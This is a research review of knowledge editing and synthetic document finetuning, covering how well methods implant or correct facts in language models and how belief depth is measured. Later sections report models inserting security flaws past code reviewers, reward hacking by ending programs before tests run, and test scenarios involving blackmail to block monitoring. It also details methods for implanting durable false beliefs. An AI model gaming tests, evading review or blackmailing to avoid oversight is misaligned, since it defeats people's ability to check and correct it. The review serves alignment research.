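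Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, turned such questions into RippleEdits, a benchmark of 5,000 edits with six kinds of test. Two require combining the edit with another fact, as in the time zone question. Others check that logical consequences hold (if an edit gives a singer a sibling, the singer must also become that person's sibling), that the edit applies when a question uses another name for the subject, and that the edit leaves existing siblings and unrelated facts unchanged. The researchers applied three editing methods to five models. The methods usually changed the target fact but did poorly on most of the other tests. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of them, though it also left many errors.

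MQuAKE, another 2023 benchmark, uses questions that require longer chains of facts. To say which currency a visitor to the Space Needle needs, a model has to connect the tower to Paris, Paris to France, and France to the euro. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that edited models do worse as the number of steps increases. Later methods try to supply the missing consequences, as *ChainEdit* (2025) does with logical rules.

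### Natural questions and free-form answers

Even the high scores on the edited fact depend on how researchers test the edit. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Yang, Sun and colleagues built QAEdit from 19,249 ordinary questions, such as "To whom was Grete Stern married?", and used only those that a model had answered wrongly. QAEdit therefore tests whether a method can correct a model's errors, whereas CounterFact tests whether it can replace true answers with false ones.

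Earlier tests had often used teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each word of the answer after being given the correct words before it. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola", a model that would have begun with the wrong first name is still given "Horacio" before predicting "Coppola", and gets half marks if the surname is right. The tests also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hides any later mistakes. Yang and colleagues let the model write its own answer until it stopped, and had another language model judge the result.

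Across six methods and three models, average success on QAEdit fell from about 96% under the old procedure to 39% under the new one. Scores on CounterFact also fell, from 97% to 56%, so the QAEdit questions weren't the main cause. ROME, MEMIT and one form of finetuning still corrected 55 to 69% of the errors, but GRACE and WISE, which keep edits in an added memory, corrected between 1 and 22%. Those two scored low mainly because the edited models gave the right answer and then said something false.

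Those figures are for single edits, each made to a fresh copy of the model. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in sequence to the same model, average success dropped to about 10%.

AlphaEdit's designers intended it for long sequences of edits, and it does last longer. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed the published efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores after 2,000 edits. On Llama 3 (eight billion weights), efficacy was 99% and the paraphrase score 93%, though the neighbourhood score had fallen from 89% to 69%. After 5,000 edits, all three scores were close to 50% on all four models tested, the score a model would get by choosing between the old and new answers at random. GPT-J's efficacy was back at 98% after 10,000 edits, but Suresh and Hariharan could not say whether this was a real recovery or a fault in the evaluation.

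They also found that AlphaEdit failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, possibly because their layers are built differently from those it was designed for. By 2,000 edits, edited models often wrote incoherent text, even though their probability scores were still excellent. A bug in the published code may be partly responsible. Slocum and colleagues, whose tests of belief depth are described in the next section, also found that AlphaEdit's edits were shallow.

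### The same answer with "not"

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* that editing has a more fundamental problem than lenient scoring. An editing method searches for the smallest change that produces a target word, much as an attacker searches for a tiny change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it. The search may find a shortcut unrelated to the sentence's meaning.

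Researchers tested whether an edit changes what a model believes by adding "not" to the prompt. After an edit that changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, a model should complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with anything but "English". The researchers made 2,000 edits with each of nine methods. On CounterFact, Llama 3 edited with MEMIT gave the new answer 98% of the time on the ordinary sentence and 69% of the time on the negated one. They then reversed the test by editing negated facts into the model, such as "is not English". When the prompt left out the "not", the model still answered with the word from the edit 82% of the time.

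This is partly because a token in an ordinary language model can draw only on the tokens before it. ROME and its successors act at the last token of the subject's name, before the model has processed the "is" or "is not" that follows. The edit therefore adds the same push towards "English" in both cases, and later layers have to cancel it if the sentence is negative.

Liu and colleagues also asked edited models whether the new statement was true or false. Qwen 2.5, edited with MEMIT, produced the new answer in 93% of CounterFact cases but judged only 37% of the statements correctly.

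Their results are more mixed than their conclusion that every method collapses on every dataset. On one of the four datasets, Wiki-Counterfact, Llama 3 gave the new answer to negated sentences only 4 to 8% of the time, although ordinary edits also succeeded less often there. Language models also handle negation poorly in general, and the main results don't include unedited models. If an unedited model often completes "is not" with "French", some of the failure comes from the model rather than the edit. This objection is weaker for the true-or-false test, which involves no negation.

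Two 2026 papers address such weaknesses by changing the method. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, edited models that fill in hidden words anywhere in a sentence and so can read in both directions. In these models, the key for a fact combines the subject with the wording of the question. They fitted each edit to several partly hidden versions of a statement, including reversed ones. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from 22% to 63% in one model and from 20% to 84% in another, while published editors for ordinary language models gain less than three points. On QAEdit, though, only 33% and 45% of previously wrong answers became even partly right.

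*Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) criticizes locate-and-edit methods for "rote memorization". Its own method stores new facts outside the model, looks up the relevant one for each question, and trains the model to reason from it. This improves the answers, but the model's weights never hold the new fact, so without the lookup the model would presumably go back to the old one.

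### Editing where the fact isn't stored

Locate-and-edit methods are named for the idea that one should find a fact before changing it. Meng and colleagues took ROME's success in the middle layers as evidence that facts are stored there. They had compared averages over many facts, whereas Hase, Bansal and colleagues checked individual facts (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, 2023).

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J and tested edits to each one at several layers. Tracing located many of the facts well outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit. ROME's average success was still above 96% at every layer tested except the last. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the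 tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

When a method nearly always works, tracing has few failures to predict. But the researchers found similar results with other methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained. They suggest this is because a model builds up information over many layers, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what the others contribute.

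A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the model stored the original belief. The old fact may still be in the weights, overridden by the edit. That would be consistent with the behavior of some edited models, which give the new answer and then label it false. Causal tracing still provides evidence about which activations carry a fact during a run, and it correctly identified the last token of the subject's name as a good place to edit.

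### What would a rational revision look like?

Some ripple effects have no agreed right answer. Suppose the Space Needle is in Paris, and someone asks which city's 1962 World's Fair it was built for. If workers moved the tower last year, the answer is still Seattle. If it has always stood in Paris, its history has to change too. Hase and colleagues point out in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that editing datasets supply a statement with no source, evidence or context, so neither the model nor the tester can tell which case applies.

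This is one of 12 problems they describe. Another is that a language model trained on many people's writing may imitate authors with different beliefs, and an edit doesn't specify whose belief it should change. Confidence is also ambiguous. A model could express 80% confidence by giving an answer a probability of 0.8, or by giving a probability of 1 to the sentence "I am 80% sure", and an edit might change only one of these.

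To get a definite standard, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right revision. They generated text about 100,000 facts, with some properties depending on others, so that a person's education made certain occupations more likely. They trained a model with 83 million weights on this text, and it memorized more than 90% of the facts. They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. It treats an edit as strong new evidence about one property, $u$ (such as education), and works out the probability of a dependent property, $d$ (such as occupation), by averaging over the possibilities:

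$$p(d \mid \text{person}) = \sum_u p(d \mid u)\, p(u \mid \text{person})$$

Hase, in *AI Safety Through Interpretable and Controllable Language Models*, illustrates this with an edit that changes whether a woman went to architecture school or art school. Suppose that 5% of architecture graduates and 70% of art graduates become artists. If the edit raises the probability that she went to art school from 0.05 to 0.95, the probability that she is an artist should rise from about 0.08 to

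$$0.95 \times 0.70 + 0.05 \times 0.05 \approx 0.67$$

The edited language model gave the new answer to the edited statement every time. But when the edit should also have changed the most likely answer to a dependent question, the model gave the right new answer only 1% of the time. It also often failed to judge the edited statement true when asked in the form "... is true".

Hase and colleagues used a small finetuning update instead of ROME, citing evidence that the two perform similarly, and they accept that a larger model might do better. Their explanation is that a language model's usual training doesn't require it to revise beliefs. The model learns to predict a fixed body of text, and a few more training steps on one sentence do little to make it infer what else must be true. But models sometimes learn more during finetuning from sources that have proved reliable than from noisy ones.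 Hase and colleagues see this as a sign that models may have some ability to revise beliefs, which a better method could use.

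## Can training on documents implant a belief that behaves like knowledge?

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) changes a model's weights through ordinary training, whereas locate-and-edit methods calculate a change and insert it. Researchers have a language model write thousands of documents in which a claim is true, then train the target model to predict their text, much as it learned from real documents in pre-training. Safety researchers had already used SDF when *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) examined the method itself. If the model finds the claim plausible, the resulting belief passes most tests that real knowledge would pass. If the claim contradicts basic science, the model may use it to solve a problem and then reject it on reflection.

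### From one claim to 40,000 documents

Suppose researchers want a model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. The full procedure, including two additions by Slocum and colleagues in the last step, has five steps:

1. The researchers prepare a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. It includes background, supporting reasons and consequences.
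2. They reduce this description to a list of key facts.
3. For each key fact, a language model lists types of document that might mention it, such as a textbook or a news article. It then comes up with ideas for each type and writes the documents in full.
4. A language model criticizes and rewrites each document, removing leftover placeholders such as "[Name here]" and any statement of the original fact.
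5. The researchers put a fixed tag in front of every document, mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages, and train the target model on the result.

The universe context also specifies some of the ripple effects that isolated edits leave open. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, doubling the distance between two bodies reduces the force to an eighth instead of a quarter. The universe context can specify whether the Earth's year then changes length or something else keeps it the same, and all the documents can be consistent with that answer.

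*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) started with 11 key facts and generated 75 document types for each, 825 in all, then one to ten documents for each idea. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents per claim, each about 500 tokens long, at a cost of roughly $80. The model usually began to favor the new claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

The tag changes what the model learns from a document. If the document's tokens are $x_1$ to $x_T$, training lowers

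$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid \text{tag}, x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Researchers mask the tag, meaning the model reads it but never has to predict it. With this tag in place, the model can learn what the documents claim about cakes while learning to raise the subject only after it sees the tag. Otherwise, it would learn that any text is likely to turn to baking temperatures. The web pages have a similar purpose.

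The tag and the web pages are both needed because a model trained on one subject tends to bring it up. One model, trained to believe a false story about the ALS drug Relyvrio, mentioned the drug when asked how to choose a career in healthcare policy. The two measures made such mentions rarer without weakening the belief much, though the mentions were still more common than in the original model. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) describes the opposite problem. The models could recall the implanted facts but often didn't use them in later tests, so Højmark and Scheurer dropped the tag and, in some experiments, the web pages.

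Most of these experiments train a low-rank adapter, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small addition to many of the model's matrices. Slocum and colleagues normally used a rank of 64, but a rank of one also worked if they trained on the documents ten times. ROME's edits also have rank one, so low rank alone can't explain why locate-and-edit methods leave the model's other answers unchanged.

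### Which documents work best

To test the effect of diversity, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the universe context. Diversity made little difference when they asked the model about the claim directly, but it greatly improved the model's use of the claim in indirect reasoning. A plausible explanation is that a model can learn to predict paraphrases by learning a few sentences, whereas a recipe, a safety manual and a news article about a bakery may have little in common except the temperature.

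Training documents easily lose diversity when a model writes them. Højmark and Scheurer found 439,000 occurrences of the name "Sarah Chen" in theirs. They then gave the writing model a list of things to avoid and put random names in its instructions.

Consistency with the universe context also matters. Slocum and colleagues had a model revise a set of poor documents with different aims. Making the documents agree with the universe context, or state the claim more directly, strengthened the belief substantially, while making them more realistic helped much less. A bug in Wang and colleagues' experiments supports this. They first reported that revision greatly increased belief, then discovered that the model writing the first drafts had never received the universe context, so the drafts sometimes contradicted it. After they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly.

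The documents' apparent credibility had almost no effect on belief. The researchers tested this by rewriting the documents to cite famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief somewhat on a few tests, but it also made the documents more generic. Hase and colleagues had hoped to build on evidence that models learn more from sources that have proved reliable. The two findings may be compatible, because a famous name doesn't show that a source has been right in the past.

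In one experiment, every training document began by stating that it was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. The warning weakened belief in the most absurd claims but had little or no effect on the others. When researchers asked the model whether such documents were trustworthy, it easily recognized that they were false. Either it doesn't make that judgement during training, or the judgement doesn't stop it from learning the content.

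### Twenty-four false claims

Slocum and colleagues used these methods to implant 24 false claims, which they sorted by how strongly each conflicts with what a model already knows.

| Class | Example of a false claim | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
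| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The researchers mainly tested Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights. For each claim, they compared SDF with prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 system prompts (instructions that a model receives before a conversation) meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they split the universe context into single-sentence claims and made an edit for each one.

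That puts AlphaEdit at some disadvantage, because it is designed to replace one short phrase with another. If a sentence such as "the amendment passed by 52% to 48%" doesn't name the amendment, the edit can't connect it to the rest of the story. If the sentence includes all the context, the edit attaches to the wrong words. Giving AlphaEdit many more rewordings of each claim didn't consistently improve the results.

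In most of the behavioural tests, another model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the true one. The researchers calculated the scores using only the responses that clearly fitted one of the two.

### Does the model use the claim?

The first group of tests concerns generality, which means using the claim where nobody has mentioned it.

Downstream tasks test whether the model uses the belief in practical work. If it believes that cakes bake at 450°F, that temperature should appear when it writes code for a smart oven or a web page for a recipe. Causal implications are questions about consequences, such as what safety rules a commercial bakery should have for hot equipment. Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from a chain of assumptions, test the belief less directly. To estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment, a model has to consider how long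 ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

SDF and prompting both did well on these tests, except on some egregious claims, and AlphaEdit mostly failed. One SDF model had learned that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When asked to debug a trading program, it added code to detect such prices and cited the invented researcher from its training documents. The beliefs also carried over to Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, though the documents were all in English. Some beliefs even affected distantly related questions. For example, a false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars.

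Spreading a belief this widely risks changing unrelated ones too. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a three-billion-parameter model revised related beliefs in the expected direction but also changed unrelated ones. An eight-billion-parameter model mostly left unrelated beliefs alone but didn't always revise the related ones by much.

### Does the belief survive a challenge?

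A prompted model can use a claim in its work without believing it, like an actor staying in character. Robustness tests therefore challenge the belief to see whether the model keeps it.

In one test, the researchers told the model it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they showed it a text supporting the claim and asked what was wrong with the text. In the third, they had a second model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. SDF beliefs mostly survived all three tests, though the egregious ones were weaker, while beliefs from prompting often did not.

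In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. The researchers implanted the claim that it had passed by 52% to 48%. After the warning, the SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed, "according to verified information", while the prompted and AlphaEdit models gave the true result. In the debate, the prompted model eventually called its account "problematic", but the SDF model kept producing explanations for the narrow margin.

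More reasoning didn't help either. The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. It changed its position while reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. While reasoning about cakes, it noted that 350°F is common advice but settled on 450°F. The researchers suggest that models may not have learned to use extra reasoning to question their own beliefs, so this result might not hold for models trained to do so.

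The inverse cube law was much more fragile. Claude 3.5 Haiku solved physics problems with it after SDF, but when Wang and colleagues showed the model descriptions of both laws and asked which was more likely to be true, it chose the inverse square law. They found a similar result with a claim about code review. They trained a model to believe that human reviewers never read code that follows a certain comment, then told it to slip security flaws into code. The model sometimes added the comment, even though it recognized the claim as false when asked to compare it with the true version. So a model can act on a claim that it rejects when asked to judge whether it is true.

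How plausible a claim is to the model before training predicts much of this. Slocum and colleagues measured plausibility as the probability that the original model assigned to the false answers in two-option questions, and found that it explained close to 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. The original model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 were much weaker predictors.

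The SDF models did often give up even plausible implanted beliefs when a web search tool returned a detailed account of the true facts. This isn't good evidence that the beliefs were shallow, because the original model gave up true beliefs to a similar extent when the search returned the false account.

### What the activations show

For the third group of tests, the researchers used two kinds of truth probe, which differ in what they learn from.

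A standard probe learns to separate true statements from false ones using examples unrelated to the implanted claims. Slocum and colleagues trained theirs on simple statements about categories, such as whether a named airline is a company or a plant, then applied it to statements about baking temperatures or gravity. An implanted belief passed only if the probe labelled the false statement true and the true statement false. Beliefs from both SDF and prompting usually passed, except for the most egregious ones.

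This test can establish little on its own, because prompted models passed it but dropped their claims under pressure. Either the probe detects something weaker than belief, or the prompt changes the belief only until someone questions it.

The researchers used an adversarial probe to look for any direction in the activations that distinguishes implanted falsehoods from true statements. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a single model with eight billion weights, and added 20 subjects on which they had implanted nothing. They trained the probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. The training data therefore included other implanted falsehoods, but never the one being tested. Detecting which subjects came from synthetic documents wouldn't have been enough to succeed, because half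 of the implanted claims were true.

This probe identified most of the falsehoods, but it missed all the SDF claims about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before it. By this test, the model represented the claims it missed the same way as true ones.

The model may still believe the claims that the probe caught. When the researchers examined such a probe, they found that it relied on features for false statements, but also on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal or surprising something is. The synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do, presumably because the model that wrote them recognized the claims as odd. A probe could detect this surprise even if the trained model fully accepted the claim, just as a person can remember being surprised by a fact without doubting it. The surprise is still a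 risk for anyone who needs the falsehood to last, because a capable model might notice it and come to doubt the claim. When asked whether they had any surprising beliefs, the models often named the implanted one.

### Belief or role-play

According to *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, current measures can't distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that is role-playing that belief. The post considers testing with harmful beliefs, which a model might refuse to role-play, but concludes that this is only a slight improvement.

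Slocum and colleagues instructed an ordinary model to pretend that a claim was true, and it answered direct questions as if it were. It was much more likely to drop the pretence when they asked it to examine its own reasoning or put it in situations where the false answer would hurt someone. For subtle claims and events before the cutoff, the SDF models kept giving the false answer even when it would do harm.

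The researchers also trained a model on conversations whose instructions said that the facts were false and that it must pretend otherwise. Once they removed the instructions, the model no longer treated the claims as true. It had apparently learned to play a role without changing its own beliefs. Training on documents usually does change a model's beliefs, even when the documents include a warning, perhaps because nothing in them asks the model to play a role.

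These experiments are evidence against the idea that the model is only pretending and would stop when the stakes rise. They don't rule out that training has made it play a role permanently. On Dennett's account, a role that predicts everything a system does is a belief, so there would be little left to argue about. Someone who thinks belief requires a certain kind of internal state could still say the model is acting.

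### A claim in the prompt and a claim in the documents

SDF needs a new training run for every set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to avoid this by training one model to believe whatever appears in a special field of its prompt. They used the same kind of documents as SDF but replaced the fixed tag with the claim itself:

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid \text{claim}, x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

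The main version of this model, based on Qwen3-8B, was trained on almost 500,000 documents about roughly 1,000 claims. The researchers then gave it claims it had never seen and compared it with the original model and with 25 SDF models, each trained on one claim. They found several differences between learning from documents and learning in context.

The first is whether the model mentions where the claim came from. When the original model went along with a claim in its prompt, it almost always referred to the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the claim and never mentioned the prompt, even in its reasoning. On simple questions, 9% of the original model's responses met this standard, compared with 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. An SDF model has an advantage here because it has no prompt to refer to.

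The researchers also used the Jacobian lens to look for signs of disbelief in the activations. The lens estimates how a middle layer's activations will affect the output and translates the result into words. They measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" came up while the model processed an answer. These words came up often in the original model when its prompt contained a false claim. In an SDF model, they came up for other false claims but not for the one in its training documents. In the new model, a false claim in the prompt looked much like a true one.

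This seems to conflict with the standard probes, which labelled prompted claims as true. But Slocum and colleagues used a larger model and the best of 20 persuasive prompts, and they examined short answers instead of running text. The lens results for the original model also came from text the new model wrote, so some of the "false" signal could be the original model's reaction to an answer it wouldn't have given.

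Claims about events after the knowledge cutoff were among the easiest to implant with SDF, because the model knew nothing that contradicted them. When the new model received claims in its prompt instead, these and the egregious claims worked less well than the others. The researchers think a model with no earlier knowledge of an event attributes the claim to the prompt. The new model was also worse than the SDF models at keeping its beliefs when a user pushed back.

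The last difference is an advantage for the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger asked each model whether various things were real or fictional, including famous fictions such as Hogwarts and newly invented names such as the "Ondari River". Learning a single false claim through SDF damaged the models' ability to tell real things from invented ones, while the new model kept most of that ability. All the models scored about the same on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, so those tests did not detect the damage.

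Sutradhar and Roger then added a round of training that rewarded the model for acting on a claim without mentioning the prompt. This raised the scores further, and the model matched SDF on some tests. But they warn that because they trained the model on their own measure of belief, it may only have learned to stop mentioning the prompt.

### Correcting errors instead of implanting them

Nearly all of this research involves implanting falsehoods, because a change is easy to see when the model knew the truth before. If researchers trained a model on documents saying that cakes bake at 350°F and it then gave that answer, they couldn't tell whether it had learned this from the documents or already knew it. Most people who want to correct a model are trying to replace a false belief with a true one, and it isn't obvious how far the results apply to that.

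The closest direct evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained models on news events that happened after the models' knowledge cutoff. They used either real articles or synthetic documents with the same total number of tokens, and the synthetic documents worked about as well. This resembles correcting an outdated belief, but it doesn't show that SDF can correct something the model has always had wrong.

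Many corrections should be easier to implant than falsehoods. Suppose a model wrongly believes that cakes bake at 450°F. It probably knows that a very hot oven browns the outside of a cake before the middle is done. A correction to a lower temperature fits this knowledge, so further reasoning should strengthen the new belief, whereas it tends to weaken an implanted belief in the inverse cube law.

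But success in the experiments was predicted by how plausible a claim seemed to the model, which is different from how true it is. If a model had been trained on textbooks that taught the inverse cube law, the inverse square law would be the egregious claim. A mistake surrounded by accurate beliefs should be easy to correct, but one supported by many other mistaken beliefs could be as hard to remove as the truth was in these experiments. Slocum and colleagues say that they tested only isolated facts, so their results give little guidance about replacing a set of connected beliefs.

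The tests also need to change when training teaches a correction instead of a falsehood. Asking a model to reason from first principles is a demanding test of a false belief, because the reasoning may lead it back to the truth. The same request pushes a corrected model towards the right answer, so it may pass even if training did very little. A tester should have the opposing debater argue for the old mistake, and should put the original model through the same debate for comparison. With a standard probe, the tester should measure how much the probe's output changed during training, since the original model may already have represented the truth while saying something else.

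Documents that correct a belief also need to be more accurate than documents that implant a false one. A universe context for a false claim can include imaginary studies and experts, and Slocum and colleagues found that their models repeated these details as facts. In a correction, each invented detail would be a new error. Warnings and apparent credibility have only a weak effect, which suggests that the model won't filter out such errors by itself. Basing the documents on real sources would reduce the risk, though the documents would be less varied if few good sources exist. It might also avoid damaging the model's sense of what is real, but Sutradhar and Roger measured that damage only in models that had learned falsehoods.

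Wang and colleagues note that models often object when asked about being taught false things, and that models that come to expect this may stop trusting what people tell them. They advise caution about using SDF outside research and recommend telling a widely used model that it has been trained this way. Both the objections and the loss of trust are smaller concerns when the training documents are accurate, so correcting errors is simpler in this respect than implanting false beliefs. Developers already use SDF for purposes other than deception. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude partly on synthetic documents that agree with its constitution, the text that sets out how the company wants Claude to behave.

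## Can a correction pass the tests and still fail?

A corrected model can pass the tests of belief depth and still not behave as its developers wanted. It may have learned the new fact but not use it, or it may respond to later training as if nobody had corrected it. Its score may be high only because its developers trained it on the test. The training can also instill the new belief properly but damage other beliefs. Experiments published in 2026 found examples of each problem.

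### Facts that a model knows and doesn't use

Højmark and Scheurer, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, trained models that could recall an implanted fact but often ignored it in their reasoning and actions. This was a problem because the researchers use SDF to study how models behave when they believe particular false things.

A model might learn from its documents that European regulators prefer cautious programming with many error checks, yet fail to apply this when asked to reorganize a web server written in TypeScript. Documents stating that European rules require error handling when reorganizing TypeScript services would be more likely to work. In some experiments, moving the documents closer to the task in this way greatly improved recall. Training three times on a smaller set of documents often worked better than training once on a larger set, even though the smaller set was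 less diverse.

The most effective measure was adding the actual test prompts to the start of the training documents. This worked well in some models, but others began to write like web pages and became poor chat assistants, so Højmark and Scheurer largely stopped using it. Their notes are informal and mostly cover two models, and they suspect that larger models would make the connections more easily.

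The remedies suit researchers who only want a model to act on a fact. They are less suitable for checking a correction, because a model that uses a fact only in tasks resembling its training documents has learned something narrower than the belief its developers intended. If the documents include the test prompts, the test can't show whether the model would use the fact in other tasks.

Slocum and colleagues had found that SDF beliefs did affect practical tasks. Part of the difference may come from their scores, which leave out unclear responses. Suppose 20 of 100 responses rely on the implanted claim, 2 rely on the true one and 78 involve neither. The model scores 20 out of 22, or 91%, although it uses the implanted claim in only 20% of its responses.

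An interpretability team at Google DeepMind found a similar problem with values when it trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing a world in which Gemini has certain good traits. Early versions became better at naming those traits when asked questions such as "What are three important values?", but did not reliably show them in conversation. Further training on example conversations changed the behaviour more dependably. Some failures appeared only over several turns. For instance, a single answer cannot reveal whether a model abandons its opinion when a user disagrees.

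### Beliefs that don't guide later learning

A belief should also affect what a model learns next. Someone who thinks a colleague's remark is a joke will learn something different from it than someone who thinks it is serious.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this with reward hacking, getting a high score on a task without doing what its designers intended. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high reward. If the reward depends on a program passing some tests, the model can learn to end the program before the tests run, so none of them fails. Models that learn such tricks sometimes become misaligned much more broadly, for example by helping people with harmful plans or trying to undermine human oversight. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because nobody trained the model to do those things.

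Inoculation prompting is one way to keep a model that learns to reward hack from picking up other bad behaviour. During reinforcement learning, developers add an instruction saying that reward hacking is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but because the instruction allowed it, the cheating is less likely to generalize. This only helps developers who control the training prompts. Jose and Stastny wanted to know whether implanting a belief before this training could have the same effect.

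Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 on about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, in which reward hacking helps developers find and repair flaws in their tests. One document is a magazine article from 2035 about how the AI industry came to welcome reward hacking. The trained model did well on the belief tests, most of which came from Slocum and colleagues. It expressed the belief much more often than the original model did, even after a warning that it had just learned something false and after a debate with another model. They also showed it examples of cheating from the later training and asked, for instance, whether its creators would be proud of such an output. On average, it was more favourable towards reward hacking than the original model was when given an inoculation prompt.

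The reinforcement learning used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. The prompt described two ways to cheat. The model trained on the documents learned to cheat sooner, but by the end both it and the original model cheated almost every time.

Each model's misalignment score was the average of ten measures. Eight came from conversations in which another model tried to draw out bad behaviour, such as deceiving a user. The other two came from scenarios in which the model could use blackmail to block a new monitoring system, or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

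After learning to cheat, the model trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs. The original model, trained without an inoculation prompt, scored between 0.25 and 0.36 in five runs. If the documents made no difference, the document-trained model would have a 1 in 126 chance of getting the four highest of the nine scores. Inoculation prompts kept the original model's scores close to those of models that never learned to cheat.

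Part of the gap existed before the reinforcement learning. The documents alone raised the score in the monitoring scenario from about 0 to about 0.9, which adds 0.09 to an average of ten measures. Jose and Stastny aren't sure why, and note that critics have called this kind of scenario unrealistic. Leaving it out gives a cleaner comparison:

| Misalignment score, without the monitoring scenario | Original model | Model trained on the documents |
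|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.265 | 0.298 |
| After learning to cheat | 0.298 | 0.432 |
| Increase | 0.033 | 0.134 |

When Jose and Stastny fixed the flaws so that cheating was impossible, the same training raised the document-trained model only to 0.334. Most of its increase therefore came from learning to cheat, which the documents should have made harmless.

Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the model's existing link between reward hacking and misalignment. Much of the magazine article, for example, is about why people used to fear reward hacking. Another possibility is that the documents taught a slightly different belief from the one the model needed. The article praises AI systems that find a loophole and report it, whereas reinforcement learning rewarded the model for exploiting loopholes. A model could believe everything in the article and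 still consider its own cheating bad. However, the model approved of its own cheating when Jose and Stastny showed it the outputs, which counts against this explanation. They accept that documents about the specific tricks might have worked better.

### Adding a link and breaking one

A second experiment shows that training on documents can affect what a model learns from later training. Jose and Stastny trained the same original model on about 19,000 documents in which AI systems that reward hack also tend to be consequentialists, meaning that they judge actions only by their results. They then taught the model to cheat as before. Afterwards, it gave consequentialist reasons for its answers to ethical questions much more often. Neither kind of training had much effect alone.

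Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can add a new association that affects later training, but has trouble overriding an old one. Before training on their documents, the model had no strong association between reward hacking and consequentialism. But it presumably already associated reward hacking with misalignment, having learned this in pre-training from a body of text thousands of times larger than their set of documents. *Alignment Pretraining (2026)* also argues that tendencies acquired early may be hard to overwrite.

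Jose and Stastny cite related work by Chloe Li and colleagues, who used documents to link a taste for certain cheeses with pro-American values. Training a model to have one trait then produced the other. This association was also new, so the same explanation fits.

The distinction between adding an association and overriding one isn't clean, because documents that present reward hacking as helpful also add an association. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that they can't say exactly what made the difference. They used one model and one set of coding problems, and trained a low-rank adapter instead of all the weights. Reward hacking may also be unusually closely tied to misalignment in the text that models learn from. Still, correcting a long-held error means overriding something, so the failed experiment is more relevant to corrections.

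OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a different kind of failure. The researchers started with a model about the size of o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well and a second on the same number about systems that behave badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

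On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies scored in the expected order. In more realistic conversations, the copy trained on documents about well-behaved AI systems and the copy trained on documents about badly behaved ones mostly got similar scores, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On tasks where the models acted as agents, average scores did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that reading about alignment at all may have mattered more than whether the AI systems in the documents behaved well.

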